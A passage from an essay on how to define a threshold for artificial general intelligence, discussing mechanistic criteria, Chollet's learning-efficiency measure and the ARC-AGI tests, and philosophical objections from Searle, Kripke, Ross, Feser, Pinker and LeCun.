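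Deutsch's test is consistent with his view that an internal process makes a system intelligent, because he thinks a sufficiently remarkable achievement would show that the process had taken place. But he has to rely more on the achievement than on the system's story of how it came about. A model trained on scientists' memoirs could invent a plausible account of why it became interested in gravity, but it could not easily fake a correct theory that nobody had thought of. The test is also far too hard to serve as a general threshold, since almost everyone would fail it.

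### Five conditions and five levels

The most specific proposal comes from Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. They complain that a definition by performance tells engineers nothing about what to build. They also point out that people do not call an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never met, yet a low test score may reflect exactly this kind of ignorance. They draw instead on cognitive science and on computer models of the mind, and name five conditions:

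- **Embodied sensory fusion.** The system represents at least two kinds of input, such as vision and movement, in one shared form, and it has learnt at least one of them through its own actions.
- **Core directives.** It has lasting needs of its own, derives goals from them and keeps exploring when nobody rewards it.
- **Dynamic schemata.** It organises knowledge in structures that it can revise one at a time, without complete retraining, and can apply to new subjects.
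- **A highly interconnected multi-expert architecture.** It has specialised parts that influence one another in both directions.
- **An orchestration layer.** It directs information between those parts, notices when it may be wrong and corrects itself without being told to.

A system's level is the number of conditions it meets, subject to two rules. An orchestration layer counts only if the system also has dynamic schemata and a multi-expert architecture. A multi-expert architecture counts only if the system has either dynamic schemata or embodied sensory fusion. A text-based agent with motives of its own and knowledge it could update would reach Level 2.

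Subasioglu and Subasioglu applied the conditions to four kinds of system, using published descriptions rather than their own tests. The two recent ones are a model for controlling robots and a leading language model that handles images as well as text. The other two, Soar and LIDA, are older designs based on theories of human cognition. "Partial" means that the published descriptions do not establish whether a system meets the condition.

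| Condition | Language model | Robot model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Core directives | No | No | No | Partial |
| Dynamic schemata | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-expert architecture | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestration layer | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Level given | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

The levels do not quite follow from the marks. The language model should be at Level 0, because its two partial conditions can count only with dynamic schemata or embodied sensory fusion, and it has neither. A partial mark raises the robot model's possible level from 1 to 2, but the partial marks for Soar and LIDA do not change their levels. Counting their partial marks the same way would give Soar a range of 3 to 4 and LIDA a range of 3 to 5.

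Soar and LIDA rank above the language model, although it can do vastly more. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept this and say it is their whole point, because a system's capability no longer indicates its architecture. A reader who started with the ordinary idea of general intelligence may instead conclude that if a system can meet three of the five conditions and still handle few kinds of problem, those three do not measure general intelligence. Somebody would then have to show that adding the other two conditions changes this.

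Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard Level 5 as necessary for what they call True Intelligence, but they do not claim it is enough. They think intelligence also involves a sixth feature, interconnectedness, which they cannot measure in a machine. Anatomists can identify a brain's networks first and then measure how strongly they are connected. In an artificial system, researchers would have to identify the parts by how they work together, so using those parts to measure integration would be circular.

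### Whether such criteria are human chauvinism

Suppose that people met aliens who had worked out the theory of relativity, and then learnt that each alien's mind was a single network with no specialised parts. Under the five conditions, these aliens would not even be candidates for True Intelligence. Block, who counted his very different Martians as intelligent, would have called that conclusion chauvinistic.

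Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-like intelligence, which means thinking by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as we do. A system can have either without the other, and their conditions concern the human-like kind. This answers the charge of chauvinism. However, Chen and colleagues claimed only human-level intelligence for language models, so a finding that the models do not think as people do is no objection to that claim.

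Their other reply is that biology's role is "evidential rather than constitutive". They do not require neurons, but the human brain is the only system known to have general intelligence, so its organisation is evidence about which designs work. That gives engineers a good reason to study it. But one working example can show at most that a design is sufficient, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu treat their conditions as necessary. Someone who had seen only birds fly could reasonably copy their wings, but would be wrong to conclude that flight requires flapping.

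A criterion can avoid this problem by being more abstract. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, wants a definition that covers organisms, machines and groups, and bases it on the information inside a system that helps it to predict and control what matters to it. He measures this useful structure as

$$C_u = I(M_t; Z_{t+\tau}^V \mid H_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the system's internal state at time $t$, $Z_{t+\tau}^V$ is whatever will matter for its success a little later, and $H_t$ is the history of what it has sensed and done. The formula measures how many bits of information the internal state contains about what will matter, beyond those in the history.

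In Djordjevic's toy example, an agent receives two bits. One says which of two actions is safe, and the other is irrelevant. A rule learner keeps only the relevant bit, while a lookup table stores the right action for all four combinations. Both always choose correctly in training, and both have exactly one bit of useful structure, though the table also stores a bit it does not need. When Djordjevic varies the number of irrelevant bits across 1,000 environments, the rule learner works in all of them and the table in only 54%.

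The measure of internal structure does not distinguish the rule learner from the table. Djordjevic separates them by how many environments they can handle, which is a behavioural measure, and by how efficiently they store and acquire information. He does not propose using useful structure alone to set the threshold, and his example shows why it would not be enough. Such a threshold would admit small lookup tables and perhaps bacteria that use chemical traces to find food.

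### Whether behaviour remains the final judge

Each of these proposals relies on some reason why its chosen mechanism matters, usually that the mechanism explains flexible behaviour. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want dynamic schemata because a system with them could generalise better. But a system might lack dynamic schemata and generalise just as well. If they would then drop the condition, their real standard is behaviour. If they would keep it, they need a reason for it other than what dynamic schemata enable a system to do.

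Subasioglu and Subasioglu concede part of the difficulty, since the evidence they ask for is mostly behavioural, but they argue that some behaviour reveals structure. For example, they claim that no system could revise one piece of knowledge without retraining unless it stored knowledge in separate, addressable structures. A high test score, by contrast, is compatible with almost any internal organisation. The distinction is reasonable, but the example is doubtful, because a language model that kept a written list of corrections and consulted it before answering could appear to have revised a single belief while its original knowledge stayed the same. Subasioglu and Subasioglu say that looking things up in this way does not count. They describe examining the system's structure directly as the ideal test, and accept that a trained network need not have neatly separate modules, provided that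 researchers can find features inside it that cause the right behaviour.

Defenders of a mechanistic threshold can find a better reply in the history of other concepts. People first recognised acids by their sour taste and their effect on dyes. Once chemists knew what acids had in common, they could define acidity by that property and use the definition to correct the earlier tests. A substance that tastes sour for some other reason is not an acid. Researchers might similarly use behaviour to identify the first clear cases of intelligence, and later rely instead on a theory of what produces it.

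This reply depends on the clear cases sharing a mechanism, and sometimes scientists find that they don't. "Jade", for example, turned out to cover two different minerals, and jewellers kept using the word for both. If people, aliens and machines solved the same wide range of problems by unrelated methods, intelligence might be more like jade than acidity. Nobody yet knows which it resembles, because human beings are the main clear case, so a list of required mechanisms would be premature even if the chemists' approach is right in principle.

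### Requiring a mechanism or ruling some out

A threshold could require wide-ranging competence and rule out certain ways of producing it, such as retrieving stored answers or passing on somebody else's, without requiring any particular mechanism. Block's argument supports only this kind of condition. The aliens with undivided minds would meet it, provided that their competence in physics did not come from looking up stored answers.

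Most of the evidence for mechanistic thresholds also supports ruling out certain mechanisms rather than requiring particular ones. Konigsberg contrasts reasoning with memorisation and with shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of a question. If he is right, memorisation and shortcuts should not count towards general intelligence, but this does not show whether a system needs core directives or an orchestration layer. Showing that it does would require an argument that no other design could do the same work, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu do not attempt.

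Ruling out mechanisms is also difficult, because the critic has to specify exactly which ones are excluded. "Statistical approximation", the phrase that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use, is too broad. It describes how well a model's outputs fit its training data, and a network could achieve a good fit by storing examples, learning general rules, or both. In terms of Marr's levels, the phrase does not specify the algorithm. To disqualify language models on these grounds, a critic has to say which algorithm they use and why it could not amount to intelligence.

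Cases that combine retrieval and reasoning are harder to judge, and are probably the usual ones. A language model might recall one step of a proof and derive the next, much as a pupil relies on the times tables in long multiplication. Anyone setting a threshold that excludes retrieval would then need to decide how much of a system's success may depend on material it has already seen.

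## The case for measuring how efficiently a system learns

One way to assess systems that mix retrieval and reasoning is to measure how much knowledge and practice a system needed before it succeeded. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses this idea to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Under this definition, even impressive skill is weak evidence of intelligence on its own. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests.

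### How developers buy skill

Developers can improve a system's performance at a known task by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. Chollet argues that with unlimited amounts of either, they can reach any level of skill at the task. In the 1960s, for example, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind that appear in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out a general method for solving such puzzles and written it into the program. Chollet says that in cases like this the developer solves the test.

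Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learnt it, and probably could have learnt many other things in the same way. A chess program may have no ability except chess. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning a broad range of new skills. This supports, without any reference to brains or bodies, Maudlin's view that the same performance can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person.

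Testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance. Suppose a programmer plays a new game, finds a winning strategy and writes it into a program, which then wins the first game it plays. Chollet would credit the program with system-centric generalisation, because it handled a situation it had not met before. It lacks developer-aware generalisation, which requires the situation to be new to the developer as well.

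He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs shows local generalisation, while a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and possibly some other animals could do it. He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience, a much narrower range than the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's measure.

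### The formula and a worked example

Chollet states his definition in terms of algorithmic information theory, the field that Legg and Hutter's Kolmogorov complexity comes from. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\left(\text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}\right)$$

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on a task.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not already supply. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test.
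- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning the task.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Data that repeats what it already knows adds nothing.

The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) states the idea more loosely as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed, and adds that general intelligence is then a matter of degree.

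Suppose two programs learn the same card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its matches. They start with the same priors, but the second needs seven times as much relevant experience. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Result | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

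The two programs do equally well on the test, but the first gets four times the intelligence score. If the second program's practice had also covered most of the situations in the test, its generalisation difficulty might be only 0.1. Its intelligence score would then be 0.1, a twentieth of the first program's.

Such numbers are harder to obtain for a real system. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle-solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at a computing cost of $0.000035 per task. They compare this score with the top three scores on the test's private tasks in 2025, but the two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. AlexNot did not need the training that neural networks do, but its search relies on pattern-matchers that people designed for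 such puzzles. It therefore has less experience and more priors than a neural network, and without a way to measure both on one scale, it is hard to say whether it used its resources more efficiently.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but raises a more basic doubt about whether it covers the whole intuitive notion. It also questions what kind of efficiency Chollet means. His formula counts information, not computing time, so a system that needed few examples but a month of computing could outscore one that needed slightly more examples and a second of computing.

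### A behavioural test that needs a history

Chollet's position lies between the two sides. To apply his measure, a tester has to observe how well a system performs but doesn't need to know which algorithm it uses. However, the tester also has to know what the system contained at the start and what it learnt from. The system's outputs don't reveal either; the two card-playing programs, for example, could produce identical transcripts.

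The measure rules out Block's lookup-table machine as intelligent. The table contains a reply to everything before the conversation starts, so its priors are as high as they can be. Chollet says that a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain to it or its developer. The same applies to the table, which is much larger. It also applies to Block's version in which the tape came about by cosmic accident, since the machine would still start with the answers.

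Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can object that a system's past should not affect how intelligent it is now. If two models now learn every new task equally fast, it sounds odd to call one less intelligent because it needed far more training to get there. Chollet's measure can avoid this result if the tester starts counting training at the beginning of the new task. Earlier training then matters only to the extent that it supplied part of the solution, and it supplied little if the task is really new. On this reading, the system's history is mainly evidence that the task was new.

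A model that has practised on a million puzzles might have stored a million kinds of puzzle, which counts as priors, or it might have become better at learning, which sounds like intelligence itself. Chollet's formula does not separate the two cleanly, because a good general method of solving puzzles also supplies part of the solution to the next one.

### Coloured grids

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make the comparison fair without measuring priors and experience directly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to extend every red line until it hits something blue.

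To equalise priors, the tasks are meant to require only knowledge that all people develop early, such as that objects hold together, how to count a few things and what it means for one shape to be inside another. To limit experience, the test gives only a few examples of each rule, and the organisers do not publish the tasks used for official scoring.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that tests showed people could solve all of its tasks without prior training. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. Large commercial models have done about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

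These scores are hard to interpret because the test cannot control what a model has already learnt. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that some models used the correct colours in their reasoning although they had not been given the colour that each number stood for. These models had apparently been trained on a lot of ARC material, which the people in the comparison had not seen, though this doesn't mean that the training included the answers to the hidden tasks.

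### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. The agent gets no rules and no stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test:

- exploring, because the agent learns what its controls do only by using them;
- building a model of the game that predicts what will happen next;
- working out what the goal is;
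- planning a route to the goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, systems that try everything score very low. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. The test therefore measures experience in Chollet's sense fairly directly, at least for experience gained during the game.

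When The Decoder described the test in March, the human baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. In ARC Prize's September account, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed a level, which is easier to match. In both accounts, people could solve every game.

The first models did very badly. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37% at the test's release, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision of its paper on the test, ARC Prize put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes errors in 160 later runs by two newer models, which often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5's prior knowledge hindered its learning when it mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and looked for a ball. Opus 4.7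 discovered that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring.

Scores then rose quickly:

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
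| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize does not name the harness behind Fable's 97.7% on its results page, but the figures it gives there for Astra and Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapter score too.

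### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had pressed for something like this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression switched on, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, so the "tripled"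 in OpenAI's title suggests that it used a different baseline.

Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings were fair if the company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

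His distinction follows from his definition. A harness that contains a strategy for a particular game gives the model priors that the harness's developers acquired by playing. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter supplies no strategy, but it lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, as the people in the comparison could.

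The adapter affected Astra's score more than OpenAI's reasoning setting did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on that setting. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to headlines that compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses. But its title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, so much of Astra's success must come from the model.

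Testing a model also always requires a harness, since some software has to show it the game and pass on its moves, so testers have to decide which parts belong to the system. The adapter score seems the better estimate of how efficiently Astra learns a new game, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

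Tools raise a similar question. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer to program. On Chollet's definition, though, it matters who wrote the tools. The program for predicting patrols would be a prior if the developers had supplied it, but Astra wrote it after watching the guards, so it is a skill acquired during the test.

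### Why a perfect score was not enough

ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it says that Astra has surpassed people by this measure.

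It still did not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a top score would not prove AGI, for reasons that fit its definition. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while people also learn skills in situations that have none of these. Learning a few dozen games efficiently is only a small part of learning "any skill a human can".

The result also covers only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, and estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. These costs count against Astra only if efficiency includes computing and energy, which Chollet's main formula leaves out.

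### What repeated saturation counts against

Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. All three ARC tests are now saturated, at least when the adapter is used for the third. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 30% in about four months, then to 99.9% in less than two more.

The test worked as intended if models improved because they became better at learning, but it failed to hold experience fixed if they improved because developers trained them on similar games. Even then, Chollet's definition would still hold, since he warned that developers could raise a system's skill simply by training it more.

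The evidence about which of these happened is mixed. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's jump to stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and so could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, with a less familiar combination of rules, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Astra may also have learnt differently from Opus 5.

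Outsiders do not know what the companies trained these models on, so they cannot calculate how intelligent the models are by Chollet's standard. This is a serious practical weakness in a definition that he wanted researchers to be able to use. New games help for a while, but once a format is public, developers can produce as much practice material for it as they want. A tester who wants to keep experience fixed has to change the type of task as well as the individual tasks, roughly as ARC Prize did when it moved from grids to games.

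ARC Prize says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that machines still can't do. Critics may see the succession of tests as moving the goalposts, but the approach is reasonable as long as ordinary people can do the tasks. If an honest search kept failing to find tasks that people learn easily and machines do not, the definition would imply that machines had general intelligence.

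The next test may not meet this condition. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. If untrained people can solve these tasks, as they could solve the games, the test will still compare machines with ordinary human learning. If only unusually inventive people can, a machine could fail the test and still learn any skill as efficiently as most people do.

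## The case that neither behaviour nor mechanism can supply a threshold

People who set thresholds by test scores, internal design or learning efficiency all assume that enough investigation could show whether a machine is generally intelligent. Two groups of critics doubt this for unrelated reasons. Some philosophers think a machine could give every right answer, whatever program it ran, and still have no intelligence. Other critics think "general intelligence" doesn't name a single property, so there is no exact boundary to find.

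### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) tried to refute the claim that programs like one from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about stories, literally understand the stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say so, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

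Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. They call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. He follows the rules and produces strings of symbols that they call answers, and nobody outside can tell these from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

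Searle's argument goes further than Block's, which rules out only one very crude process, a lookup table, and leaves open that a richer one would be intelligent. Searle's conclusion applies to every program, because a person could follow any program's rules without understanding what the symbols mean. In Marr's terms, Searle denies that anything at the algorithmic level is sufficient for understanding, so on his view even a complete description of a model's algorithm could not show that it understands.

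Searle accepts that machines can think, since brains are machines, but says that only a machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could do so. He does not identify the physical features that give brains these powers, so a tester could not use his criterion to decide whether some other machine qualifies.

The most common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the calculations in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

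Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

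Searle's second reply is better than his first. The system might understand Chinese even though the man who contains it doesn't, just as a man's immune system can distinguish measles from mumps even if he cannot. But Searle is right that this possibility is no reason to believe that the system understands, so anyone who claims it does needs an independent reason. One might be that the program keeps track of who ordered what, who was angry and why, and uses this to answer any question about the story, though Searle would call that more symbol manipulation.

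Understanding may also differ from general intelligence. If general intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of problem, someone could agree that Searle's Chinese room understands nothing and still call it intelligent, at least within the range of what it can do. Searle's argument counts against a behavioural threshold only if general intelligence requires understanding in his sense.

### Plus and quus

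A different argument starts from a puzzle in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) explains the puzzle in detail. Kripke imagines somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57. He then defines a function, "quus", that gives the same result as "plus" if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
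|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A perfect score on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 fits both addition and quus, which give the same answers when both numbers are below 57. A correct answer to 68 + 57 rules out quus, but it doesn't rule out a similar function that departs from addition at 1,000. That function matches addition on all of the million pairs below 1,000. Any finite record of correct answers also fits some function other than addition.

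This case resembles the earlier one about multiplication tables, but Kripke argues that looking inside the machine does not settle which function it computes. A circuit that adds digit by digit and has no part that checks for 57 will return 125 unless it malfunctions, and what counts as a malfunction depends on which function the machine is supposed to compute.

An eight-digit pocket calculator shows an error when someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. It may be an adding machine that has run out of digits, or it may be correctly computing a function that equals the sum up to 99,999,999 and "error" above that. Both descriptions fit every problem that anyone could enter and every detail of the wiring. The designer can say which function she intended, but the circuit alone doesn't determine which description is right.

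Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, turned the puzzle into an argument about minds:

1. Some human thinking has a completely definite form. A person who squares a number is squaring it, and is not doing something that merely gives the same results so far.
2. No physical process is that definite, because it always fits other functions equally well.
3. Such thinking is therefore not wholly physical.

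Ross holds that the whole form of squaring is present in a single act. Someone who really squares 4 is doing something that would give the right result for any other number too, apart from slips and limits of memory. A machine, he says, only simulates this. It adds "the way puppets walk", and we call this "adding" because its results are reliable.

Kripke concluded, more sceptically, that no fact about a person settles whether they mean plus or quus either. In the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, a person counts as meaning addition if they use "plus" in a way their community accepts. Ross replies that people cannot consistently deny that they ever add, because denying it requires a definite idea of addition. Feser adds that if nobody ever reasons in a definite form, no argument, including the sceptic's, is valid.

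These replies show serious drawbacks to denying that thought is definite, but they do not quite establish Ross's first premise. People can define addition, distinguish it from quaddition and prove theorems about both, but this may not require a mental state that by itself settles infinitely many cases. A sceptic could say that people's definitions get their definite meaning from how a community uses them. Ross would reply that a community's use is also a finite record.

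The calculator's wiring doesn't determine which ideal function it is meant to compute, but it does determine what the calculator would do with every sum it can accept. For a threshold, the latter matters more, because anyone asking whether a system can handle new problems wants to know what it would do if it met them. Someone who defines general intelligence as a capacity therefore doesn't need to settle which function the system is meant to compute.

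### Feser's reply to Chen and colleagues

Edward Feser, the philosopher who defended Ross's argument, rejects Chen and colleagues' claim that current models have human-level intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first objects that they define general intelligence by the ability to do cognitive tasks, which is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is so broad that a mere simulation would meet it, just as pyrite would count as gold if "gold" meant any yellowish metal.

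On his own account, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence but does not constitute it, much as water is clear and liquid because of its chemical composition.

Feser's main argument uses Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics, rather than the quus example. An algorithm responds to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning. Because the word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, a good enough algorithm can produce text that seems to show a grasp of the concept. When someone exposes a failure, developers can add data and refine the algorithm, but Feser thinks this only makes the simulation more convincing. He compares this to stage magic, where Penn and Teller can improve their tricks without getting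 any closer to real magic, because their methods are sleight of hand and illusion.

For this reason he rejects Chen and colleagues' inference to the best explanation. He thinks the methods of AI show directly that its apparent intelligence is mimicry, so there are no rival hypotheses to weigh, just as nobody watching Penn and Teller weighs real magic against trickery. He would treat any further success by AI as better mimicry, so none would count against his view.

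The analogy works less well for solving problems than for understanding. A conjuror only appears to saw an assistant in half, whereas a program that produces a valid proof has really produced one. Feser can say that the program does not understand the proof, but Chen and colleagues' claim about the range of models' abilities could still be true.

### What the argument implies about brains

Neurons respond to voltages and chemicals, not to the meanings of words. If responding only to physical properties prevents a computer from thinking, it should prevent a brain from thinking too. Searle avoids this conclusion by treating it as an empirical fact that brains produce understanding. He argues that a program alone is not enough to produce understanding, which leaves open the possibility that the brain's other physical properties produce it.

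Ross cannot make this exception and doesn't want to. He says that functions linking brain states are as indeterminate as functions linking the states of a machine, so adding can't be either kind of function. He concludes that human beings are not just physical objects. Feser agrees, but holds that people normally need their brains to think. On his view, damage to a brain can prevent thought just as damage to a printed sentence can prevent it from conveying its meaning, even though the meaning is not made of ink.

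The position is therefore consistent, but it gives no reason to single out computers if brain activity is sufficient for thought. Anyone who believes that it is must reject one of Ross's premises, and without that premise his argument no longer rules out thinking machines.

The argument alone does not exclude machines. It implies that physical processes are not enough for thought in either a machine or a brain, yet people think. A commenter on Feser's 2026 post asked how anyone could know that God would not give a soul to a sufficiently sophisticated robot. Another replied that a robot is an artefact, whose makers impose its form from outside, whereas a human being is a natural substance with a built-in power to reason. Feser draws a similar contrast in his 2013 paper. Much of the case against machines then depends on this distinction, which neither testing behaviour nor inspecting the algorithm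 could confirm.

### One name for many abilities

Critics of the second kind don't assume an immaterial mind or a special power of the brain. When GPT-3 was a leading language model, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in a letter to the blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that general intelligence was "meaningless" as a description of machines. He found most definitions of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem.

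Pinker would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than a machine with general intelligence, and asked who would care whether the best automated driver was also a good baby-sitter.

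Pinker's prediction has held up less well than his argument. GPT-6 Astra can now write its own programs and learn the rules of unfamiliar games, which makes it more than a collection of gadgets in his sense. But he can still say that no single ability explains this. By his definition, a system could be general by having very many of the intelligences he describes.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him more fully as saying that people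 seem general to themselves only because the problems they can apprehend are the ones they can think of.

A counting example shows how small that range could be. Ten coins in a row can land in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. A rule that sorts these rows into "yes" and "no" gives one answer for each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, or about $10^{308}$. Almost none of them can be stated much more briefly than by listing all 1,024 answers. People can learn a rule like "more heads than tails", but they would have to memorise a typical rule answer by answer.

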